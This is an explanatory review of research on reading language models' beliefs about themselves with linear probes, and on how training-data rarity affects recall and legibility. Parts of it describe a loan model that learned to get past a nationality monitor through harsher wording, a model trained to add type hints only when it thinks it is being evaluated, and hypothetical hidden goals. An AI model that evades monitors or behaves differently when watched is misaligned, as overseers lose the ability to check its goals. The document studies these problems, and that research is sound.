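# Training-data frequency and the legibility of rarely stated beliefs in language models

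## What it means to read a belief from a language model

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). People who build or oversee these models often want to know what a model takes to be true, and asking it is not always enough. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point to assistants that gave more false answers when the prompt described a less educated user, which suggests the models had the right information and did not use it. Interpretability researchers therefore try to read beliefs from the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

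The usual test cases for reading a model's beliefs are familiar facts. Some facts appear thousands of times in training text and others only once or twice. Models recall the rare ones, known as long-tail facts, less reliably. Facts about a particular model, such as what its developers trained it to do, may be among the rarest, and safety researchers would especially like to check whether the model believes them.

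### From a sentence in the training text to a probe score

A language model picks up facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the procedure in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the passage would get a higher probability next time. After "The capital of France is", the adjustment raises the probability of "Paris".

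One such step does very little. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining text and saw knowledge build up through many tiny updates, which faded unless the fact appeared again. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments that added invented facts to the training text of small models (360 million weights). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

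In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on dialogues, preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. In one common method, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer.

When the finished model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a vector for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 entries. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from activations by a weighted sum. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained theirs on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", along with false ones of the same form. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the activation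 at the final full stop, where the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence. After subtracting the average activation, which leaves a vector $\tilde{h}$, they computed

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}),$$

where the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe means choosing the weights $w$ so that $p$ comes out near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found one more simply, by subtracting the average activation of the false sentences from the average activation of the true ones. Either way the probe has no access to the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

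The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case, here a true sentence, above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true sentences the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false sentences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but ranks false sentences above true ones.

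A high probe score can still mislead, because the wording of the sentences may be enough to predict the answer. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a score can be interpreted only against a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the highest score the full input could yield. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including one on truth, against a floor based on the input text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

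### What would justify the word "belief"

No theory of belief is generally accepted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes accounts that look for an internal representation from accounts that define belief by its match with behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein look for internal representations for a practical reason. Researchers can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they pick happens. A language model cannot collect the dollar and may have no preference for receiving it, but researchers have complete access to its internals.

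Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is weak evidence. In their earlier work, a set of probes that had scored over 80% on common facts fell to 40–60% once the test included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *Coherence* requires that a claim and its denial get opposite readings, that paraphrases get the same reading, and that the method also work on compound sentences. *Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work for every subject, from cities to numbers; without it, nobody could trust a reading in a domain where the right answer is unknown. *Use* requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces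 output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark, for example, took a truth direction from sentences about cities and added it to a model's activations for false Spanish–English translations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false translations true as confidently as it labels true ones, the intervention reached 0.85 in a model with 13 billion weights.

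*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that finding the concepts active in a model is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and even a complete proposition could be the content of a belief or of a goal. Chalmers therefore aims to recover the attitude together with the proposition. On most of the theories Chalmers reviews, an internal state gets its content from some mixture of information (what the state correlates with) and use (what it causes). A probe supplies evidence of information, and an intervention supplies evidence of use. Chalmers also separates beliefs stored in the weights, which are like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgments active in the activations at a given moment. Since a probe reads activations,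 it can reach a stored belief only if the prompt makes that belief active. Chalmers suggests a thinner notion of attitudes that leaves open whether models have minds. In this sense, a thermostat represents a temperature of 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has a mental life. This thin sense of "belief" is enough for most of the research on probes.

The word "belief" seems to fit some language models much better than others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and found that, for highly capable models, it predicted responses to new prompts. The results on coherence are more mixed. The experiments in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) seldom found exactly coherent degrees of belief, although modest adjustments were generally enough to make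 them coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports about a 4.5-fold spread among seven frontier models in how well their probability judgments obeyed the law of total probability, which requires an event's overall probability to equal the weighted average of its probabilities across the possible cases.

### Encoding, recall and legibility

A language model *encodes* a fact if its weights store it, so that some context brings it out. The model *recalls* the fact if it also produces it when asked in varied ways, so a model can encode a fact without recalling it. *Legibility* is how reliably an outside observer can read a model's beliefs from its activations, and it depends on the observer's tools as well as on the model.

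A model's recall can fail separately from its other abilities. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a mild split between abilities. A model trained on one sentence repeated many times could often give roughly the right answer, but it was worse at applying the fact or combining it with others than a model trained on varied statements. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found a starker split in *Inside-Out* (2025). They asked three open models about 1,700 questions on matters such as spouses and record labels, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a linear classifier on other questions to judge answers from the models' activations. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong candidate when the researchers added it to the list by hand. The classifier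 could therefore identify correct answers that the model was very unlikely to give.

A belief can be illegible to a probe even when the model stores the fact and states it easily. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on layers 4 to 10 using plain sentences about cities. The probes were nearly perfect on other sentences of that kind, but their AUROC was close to 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The model still stored where Paris is, but the probes had learned a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain sentences and negatively in negated ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

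Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a reversal on questions about the model itself. They fitted a factuality direction on generic questions and then replayed a scripted conversation about AI consciousness. Readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but flipped for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). This is less clearly a failure of legibility than the negation case, because a model's answers may also shift over such a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role that the conversation suggests, in which case the readings could reflect a real change in the model.

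An answer can also be available and readable in a model that never encoded it. A model does not need to have stored the sentence "37 + 15 = 52", since it can work out the sum instead of recalling it. Poulis and colleagues found truth directions for such equations too, though only in later layers than for simple facts about cities. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measure encoding and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and call the corresponding case for facts "inference without encoding".

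### The beliefs a model may have about itself

"The model's beliefs about itself" covers at least three things. A *standing belief about itself* concerns a lasting fact, such as which company trained it. This kind is most like the belief about Paris because a sentence can state it, and developers can put that sentence into the training text as often as they like.

A model's *belief about its own dispositions* concerns what it wants or tends to do, for example that it tends to agree with whoever is talking to it. (Chalmers uses "dispositional" differently, for any stored belief.) A model can have the disposition without the belief, or the belief without the disposition. Chalmers remarks that a system can be sycophantic while its concept of sycophancy is inactive, or without having the concept at all. Finding the internal activity behind flattery would therefore not show that the model believes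 it flatters people. Probing for the goals themselves is also difficult. Probes suit belief-like states, and Chalmers notes that there is no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about what those goals are.

A *situational belief* concerns the present context, such as the belief that this conversation is a test. Training text can describe what tests of AI systems look like, but it cannot identify a future conversation as one. The model has to infer from the prompt whether it is being tested, so the belief is more like a sum it works out than a capital city it has stored.

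### The argument from rarity

The argument that connects rare facts with these beliefs has two premises and a conclusion:

- Legibility falls when training text rarely states a fact.
- Training text rarely states truths about a given model's goals, training or deployment.
- Therefore a model's beliefs about its own goals, training and deployment are hard to read.

The premise about legibility is based on a well-documented pattern in recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that in OLMo, an open language model, the logarithm of a fact's frequency has a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalls the fact correctly. The argument extends this pattern from what a model can say to what an observer can read. The premise about training text assumes that most pretraining text is about things other than the model being trained,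 and that much of it was written before the model existed.

"Rarely states" can refer to how often a subject, the truth about it, or a competing falsehood appears in text. Suppose 10,000 passages in the training text name a certain model. Of these, 20 correctly identify the company that trained it and 500 name the wrong company. The model is then a common subject, but the truth about its origin is rare, and the falsehood is 25 times as frequent.

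Researchers rarely count actual statements of a fact, since that would require someone or something to understand every passage. *LMEnt* (2025) lists the usual substitutes: the number of documents that mention the relevant terms, the number of times the terms appear together, and the frequency of short word sequences. A popular choice is the co-occurrence count, the number of training passages that contain both of the things a fact connects. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact each time its subject and object share a sentence, whether or not the sentence expresses the relation between them. "The night train from Paris crossed half of France" would therefore count towards Paris being the capital of France, as would a sentence denying that it is. Counting mentions of the subject alone includes even more irrelevant passages. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*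 suggests that such overcounting may be why studies of natural text have reported much slower learning than experiments that control each exposure.

The number of rival false statements matters for a different reason. When the truth about a model's origin is rare in the training data and little else is written on the subject, the model may have no settled belief for a probe to find. When the truth is just as rare but the data names the wrong company 500 times, the model may hold a firm false belief, which a probe might read accurately. An observer who scored the probe against the truth would still mark that reading wrong.

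## Arguments over whether rarity makes a model's beliefs about itself hard to read

The argument from rarity draws on worries from two separate discussions. Researchers working on probes asked whether a model would represent the truth of statements that no human could check. People writing about chatbots asked what a model can know about the character it plays when little of its training text describes that character. Participants in both discussions also gave reasons to doubt the argument's conclusion.

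### Whether a model works out if a sentence is true

Ordinary truth probes need labelled sentences, and nobody can confidently label sentences about what a model wants. Collin Burns and three colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to do without labels. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the model's activations for both. After a correction for the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, it looks for a probe $p$ that keeps the following quantity small across all the questions:

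$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

Here $x^+$ is the text with "Yes" and $x^-$ the text with "No". The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second term penalises uncertain outputs. It is 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both outputs are 0.5. Across the test datasets, CCS averaged about 71% accuracy, against 67% when the researchers asked the models directly.

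In 2022 Burns discussed whether such a method could work on future models that know more than people do, and raised two worries. First, the truth of a given sentence may not be useful enough for the model to compute. MuZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level, has concepts that nobody has connected to language, and a language model's best knowledge might be similarly cut off from sentences. Second, a model trained on human text will represent "what a human would say", and a probe may find that feature instead of the model's own view. Burns suspected that the models of the time might represent nothing beyond what a human would say.

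Neither worry is about how often training text states a fact, but both bear on the argument because the people who wrote the pretraining text did not know the truth about a particular model's goals, just as they did not have superhuman knowledge. The model's goals are a harder case, though. A human asked about an unsolved problem in physics would say "I don't know", but people have written a great deal about what AI systems want, so "what a human would say" about a model's goals may be a definite but wrong answer.

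### A character assembled from other characters

The premise that pretraining text rarely states truths about a given model resembles an argument in *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay on how chatbots acquired their personalities. According to the summary in *Jan's Shortform*, developers asked models to predict the words of a helpful AI assistant when the training data contained nothing about such an assistant. The developers' instructions and later training constrained the character only lightly. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most of the character's noticeable qualities come either from early human choices or from the model's attempts to fill in details nobody specified. Telling the character it is a next-token predictor does not help, because a predictor's words depend on the text it is predicting, which here is the character's own speech.

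One reader compared the task to playing an alien in a role-playing game. The briefing describes the alien's planet and climate but not its favourite video game, so a player asked about the game has to invent an answer and stick to it. If this comparison is right, a model's weights may contain no answer to some questions about the assistant. A probe could read the answer once it was invented, but it would not reveal an earlier belief, because none existed.

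Text about AI assistants was once scarce but is now common in training data. These descriptions shape what the next generation of models learns about itself, although a passage about last year's model may be false of this year's. People disagree about how much such text matters. A commenter on the essay, evhub, argued that stories about misbehaving AI might slightly shift the odds between a good character and a bad one, but that the far stronger pressure of post-training then overwhelms this effect. Another commenter replied that several characters, some of them deceptive, could behave identically throughout post-training, and that the training text might determine which of them the model ends up with.

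Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a fuller account of where the character comes from. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In one of their examples, someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued it by saying the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. The opening words presupposed a secret goal, so the model had to supply one, but the example shows how readily a model can describe its own goals with material written about other AI systems.

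The same account undermines the argument's conclusion. If a model builds the Assistant from characters it has simulated many times, it can have a well-developed internal representation of a trait such as deceitfulness even when no text describes the Assistant as deceitful. An observer could use the many liars in ordinary text to find the activation pattern for deceit, then look for that pattern when the Assistant speaks. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models reuse representations in this way. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, usually still work when they are trained on a pretrained model and applied to its post-trained version. In one study, narrow training on bad behaviour made GPT-4o misbehave broadly, and the feature that most strongly controlled the change also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining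 text.

Marks and colleagues caution that this evidence may be skewed by what interpretability tools can detect. Representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it first learns in post-training, in which case researchers would find mostly reused ones.

They also list traits that seldom appear in fiction, including comfort with being switched off, the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and real uncertainty about one's own nature, and they recommend adding text that depicts characters with these traits. If a model learned one of these traits in post-training without such a character to draw on, its representation of the trait might be hard to read. On this account, legibility depends on how often text depicts the trait in anyone, which can be very different from how often text truthfully attributes it to the model.

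### Prediction can depend on facts that nobody states

Burns thought that future models would probably represent whether a sentence is true, even when no human knew the answer. Burns first claimed that if a prompt contained many very hard questions that the model could answer and humans could not, each followed by the correct answer, a good predictor should expect the next answer to be correct too. Burns also claimed that to predict this, the model would have to register that the speaker had been telling the truth. Whether the earlier sentences are true is therefore useful for prediction, much as the tone of a film review helps to predict how the review will continue. Burns put the probability that such models would represent truth at about 75–80%, but much of that depended on developers being able to adjust the prompt or the training if it did not happen by default.

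The second claim relies on the general point that a model learns a feature because doing so reduces its prediction errors, whether or not the text names that feature. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants, including things the story leaves unsaid.

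Burns's reasoning is less reassuring when the fact is about the model itself. The name of the company that trained a model helps predict only the passages that depend on it, and pretraining data may contain very few of these, so a rarely stated fact may also be rarely useful. Post-training makes dispositions more useful for prediction, because nearly every training example is then a reply from the Assistant, and a tendency to flatter or refuse affects a large share of the words in those replies. Marks and colleagues argue that a model simulating the Assistant must maintain a psychological picture of it, including preferences, goals and beliefs, and that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. On this view, a model can learn a great deal about the Assistant from text that never describes it, and some models can describe tendencies that their training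 examples showed but never named.

Facts that help a model predict text are likely to be somewhere in its activations, but a linear probe may not be able to read them. In a reply to Burns, one commenter accepted that a capable model would represent truth in some sense, but thought the important question was how simple that representation would be to decode. The commenter saw less reason to expect a simple link to sentences in ordinary language when the knowledge goes beyond what humans understand.

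A model can also infer a fact about itself from the prompt instead of recalling it. If a prompt begins by naming the company that runs a chatbot, the model can use that name even if its weights don't store it. Recall and inference can also work together. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when someone is evaluating it. The trained model added them when a prompt stated or implied that an evaluation was under way. It had learned the rule from the documents, and the prompt gave it reason to believe that the rule applied.

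How often training text states something therefore sets no fixed limit on the beliefs a model infers, but the evidence available to the model can limit them. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist compares models to amnesiacs whom people keep putting into partly visible, possibly fake situations. If a prompt contains too little evidence to tell a test from real use, a model should be unsure, and an uncertain probe reading might be accurate.

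### Many features can look like the model's belief

Even if a model represents its own view, a probe may pick up someone else's. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency requirement in CCS does almost nothing to prevent this. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output $h$ for the text ending in "Yes" and $1-h$ for the text ending in "No". The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both of the method's penalty terms are zero, even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

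The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes separated the two random words perfectly. In another test, the prompt included a random opinion of the review from a fictional expert, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. In a third, Alice disliked capitalism and always answered wrongly when a text was about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

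These results show that CCS can miss the truth, but it is less clear what it found instead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second test may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion.

Burns had expected few enough rival features for researchers to find them all and choose between them, and thought that even a thousand or so would be workable. He reasoned that a model might represent both what it believes and what a human would say, but that representing what Bill Gates in particular would think would be of little use unless the prompt called for it. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a model predict internet text. Robert Huben, another critic they cite, similarly objected that a model that can role-play many kinds of people might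 have hundreds of truth-like features, which would conflict in overlapping ways.

A probe meant to read a model's beliefs may instead learn something else, such as what a human would say. This does little harm for common facts, because such a probe will still report that Paris is the capital of France, and researchers can use labels to detect a probe that has learned something less accurate. For a model's beliefs about itself, probes that have learned different things are likely to give different answers, and nobody has dependable labels to choose between them. Even labels would not fully solve the problem because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows as opposed to what people think it knows.

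Burns's proposed test for telling the candidates apart also works less well here. On a question that is too hard for people, the human-like feature should be around 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be far from 50%. The test relies on people having no settled opinion, but they may have one about whether AI systems secretly want power, so both features could be far from 50%. Varma (2024), in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, suggests looking for differences between how the model represents truth and how it represents everything else, since consistency cannot separate them.

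The rarity of true statements in text matters here mostly because it leaves an observer with fewer checked examples to test a probe on and gives rival accounts more room to diverge from the truth. Even if the activations represented the model's belief in a very simple form, the observer would still not know which direction to trust.

### Goals that no belief describes

A more basic difficulty arises when the model has a goal but no belief about having it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that learned to assess loan applications. It wrote a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the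 disfavoured applicants in more critical language.

The model might have done this by planning to hide what it was doing. It might equally have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, without representing the reason internally. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say the question needs further investigation. If it was a reflex, a probe for the belief "I favour certain nationalities" would find nothing because the model would not hold that belief. Training it on a thousand documents about biased loan models would not create the belief unless the model learned to connect them with itself.

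Smith and colleagues also describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these moves, yet the program may have no internal feature for them, because each one may result from its search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues call such a pattern tacit. They doubt that language models work quite this way, but offer the case as proof that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a single internal cause. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticises a strong version of the idea that networks represent things as distinct features. According to a later note in the essay, its title should have been firmer.

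Marks and colleagues describe another possibility, the router view. If developers train an assistant to keep users engaged, the model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to which one the user seems likely to enjoy. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of the characters had that goal. A researcher who read every belief of the active character could miss it.

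Whether these cases involve hidden beliefs or no beliefs depends partly on the definition of belief. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in defining belief by how well it predicts behaviour, so the loan model could count as having a belief that no probe can detect. If belief requires an internal representation, the model has no such belief. Under either definition, the probe detects nothing because of how the model produces its behaviour, regardless of what the training text contains.

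Not knowing a model's goals also makes its beliefs harder to check from the outside. When a dog walks to its bowl, an observer who assumes that it wants food can infer that it expects to find some. Knowing any two of belief, desire and action helps an observer infer the third. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can make reasonable guesses about what animals want but have no such starting point for language models. Researchers therefore have to work out a model's beliefs and goals together, often from text alone.

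### Observations that would support or undercut the argument

The argument applies best to a model's standing beliefs about itself, because a sentence can state them. A good test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of documents that state an invented fact about its origin, then keep only the copies that recall the fact equally well in varied wording. If a truth probe trained on ordinary facts did worse on the copies that saw fewer documents, rarity would be making the fact harder to read as well as harder to recall. If the probe did equally well on all the copies, rarity would only make such facts harder to learn. Researchers could add an equally rare fact about another model to see whether the difficulty comes from rarity or from the fact being about the model itself. They would also have to score the probe against the answer the model consistently gives, even if that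 answer is false.

Counting true statements is probably the wrong way to measure how common a model's beliefs about its own dispositions are in training data, since a model can borrow a trait from other characters or learn it from examples of its own behaviour. The rarity argument could instead be based on how often a trait is depicted. To test this version, researchers could train one model to flatter and another to be indifferent to shutdown, check that both describe their own tendencies equally accurately, and build probes for both traits from characters in ordinary text. Flattery is presumably depicted more often, so the argument would gain support if the probes could read the first model's belief but not the second's, and lose support if they read both equally well. If a model cannot describe its tendency, a probe that finds nothing would be weak evidence, because there may be no belief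 to read.

The argument is weakest for situational beliefs. No training document identifies a particular future conversation as a test, so document frequency cannot explain why a probe works on some conversations and not others. Rarity could still matter through the model's background knowledge of what tests look like. Evidence for this would be a model that already behaves differently in a certain kind of test, but whose belief a probe can read only after the model is trained further on documents describing such tests. A probe that reliably reads the belief in a kind of test too new for any document to have described would be evidence against it, provided that the model's behaviour shows it has recognised the test and the probe is not simply responding to unusual wording in the prompt.

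## Corpus counts and the recall of rare facts

The argument from rarity builds on language models' poor recall of rare facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) documented this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models that are old and small by current standards. A model may fail to recall a rare fact because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but cannot produce it. The 2023 measurements could not distinguish these two explanations, but newer work does.

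### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. They used entity linking, in which software recognises names in a text and matches each to an entry in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. These counts are rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

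Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Counts of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times. This suggests that how often the two entities appear together matters more than how often either one appears.

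People who could see the relevant background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. Models also did well on them when the prompt included a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. The models' difficulty was therefore in recalling the facts.

To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. The two models differed little on rare questions because the first already did badly on them. The experiment shows that thousands of relevant documents help, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the first one or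 two. A fact about a particular language model may never appear in more documents than that.

Larger models did better at every frequency. But Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ weights to match human accuracy on them.

### Rare facts in newer models

The link between frequency and accuracy still appears in small models. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports a more careful count for nanochat, a small open model, using another language model to check that each counted document supported the answer. Accuracy on questions with more than 50 such documents was more than double that on questions with 1–5. The smallest version of nanochat showed no such increase, perhaps because it had too little capacity to memorise the facts.

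The largest models now recall something about most obscure subjects, though often only part of the information on the web. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements between web pages that standard quality filters discard. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another as 27 August. The researchers turned 1,094 such disagreements into questions for 32 models. The three best models gave at least one documented answer, and no wrong one, more than 97% of the time. The best of them gave both answers to only 52% of the questions.

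Pan and colleagues also counted the documents on each side of a disagreement. Models had fewer complete failures when more documents supported the more common account, and they gave both accounts more often when more documents supported the rarer one. Likewise, if a model's training text usually names the wrong maker, more discussion of its origin might help it recall some answer, but its chance of recalling the true one may depend on how often the text states that answer.

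These are associations, since Pan and colleagues had to count documents in a public corpus instead of each model's own training data. Kandpal and colleagues offer some reassurance about this substitution. The five corpora they examined ranked trivia questions by number of relevant documents in much the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A model that gives only one date may also have stored the other, so an incomplete answer does not show that the other date is missing from the weights.

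### One fact through the tests of storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues designed their study to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Because the developers of the commercial models do not release the weights, all the tests rely on what the models write.

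One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two tests check whether a model has stored this fact. In one, the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and has to continue the text. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Both tests recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the pretraining data.

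Four further questions test recall without the passage. Two name the band and ask for the bassist. The other two name Paterson and ask which band he formed with the three musicians. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is phrased as someone might ask it in conversation.

Each model answers every question eight times, and a grading model compares the answers with the article. The score for a question $q$ is

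$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i},$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers and $i$ the number of incorrect ones. Vague or partly correct answers do not count either way. A model encodes the fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tests. It knows the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

Suppose a model continues the passage correctly in six of eight attempts. Its score is 0.75, so it encodes the fact. Without the passage, it names Paterson in seven attempts at one question and six at the other. On the reversed questions, it names the band in five attempts at one and three at the other. The last score is 0.375, so the fact does not count as known, even though the model answered the other three questions correctly in most attempts.

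The researchers then ask the four questions again with thinking switched on, so the model writes intermediate text before it answers. If all four scores exceed 0.5, the fact counts as recalled with thinking. Otherwise, it counts as a recall failure. The storage tests never allow thinking, because a model might then work out the answer from other facts.

The results for four of the models, as percentages of the facts, were:

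| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

(The small remainder consists of facts that a model answered correctly with thinking despite failing the storage tests.)

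GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 25–33%. The smallest Gemma model had not stored most of the facts. Increasing Gemma's size from one billion to 27 billion weights removed most of its storage failures, but increased the number of facts it had stored and could not recall. Some of the errors that Kandpal and colleagues recorded may also have been failures to recall stored facts, which a single accuracy score cannot separate from failures to store them.

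To test the effect of rarity, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the unpopular facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the unpopular ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. Every frontier model in the study showed a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

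Part of the contrast may come from the tests. Passing one of two tests with a long passage as a reminder is much easier than passing all four without it, and a test that a model almost always passes cannot show a large gap. A rare fact might be stored just firmly enough for the model to recall it with the passage. Calderon and colleagues checked whether the models were only barely passing by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. The encoding rates of frontier models stayed close to their ceiling, so these models produced the facts consistently once they had the passage.

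Page visits also measure readers' interest and only indirectly reflect how often training text states a fact. Calderon and colleagues expect a direct count to show an even stronger effect.

### What brings a stored fact out

In 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that followed the article's phrasing and conversational versions of them. The order of the two entities mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. This disadvantage disappeared when the models could choose from four options, and nine of the 13 models then did better on the reversed questions. A model can therefore recognise Love and Money as Paterson's band without being able to recall the name.

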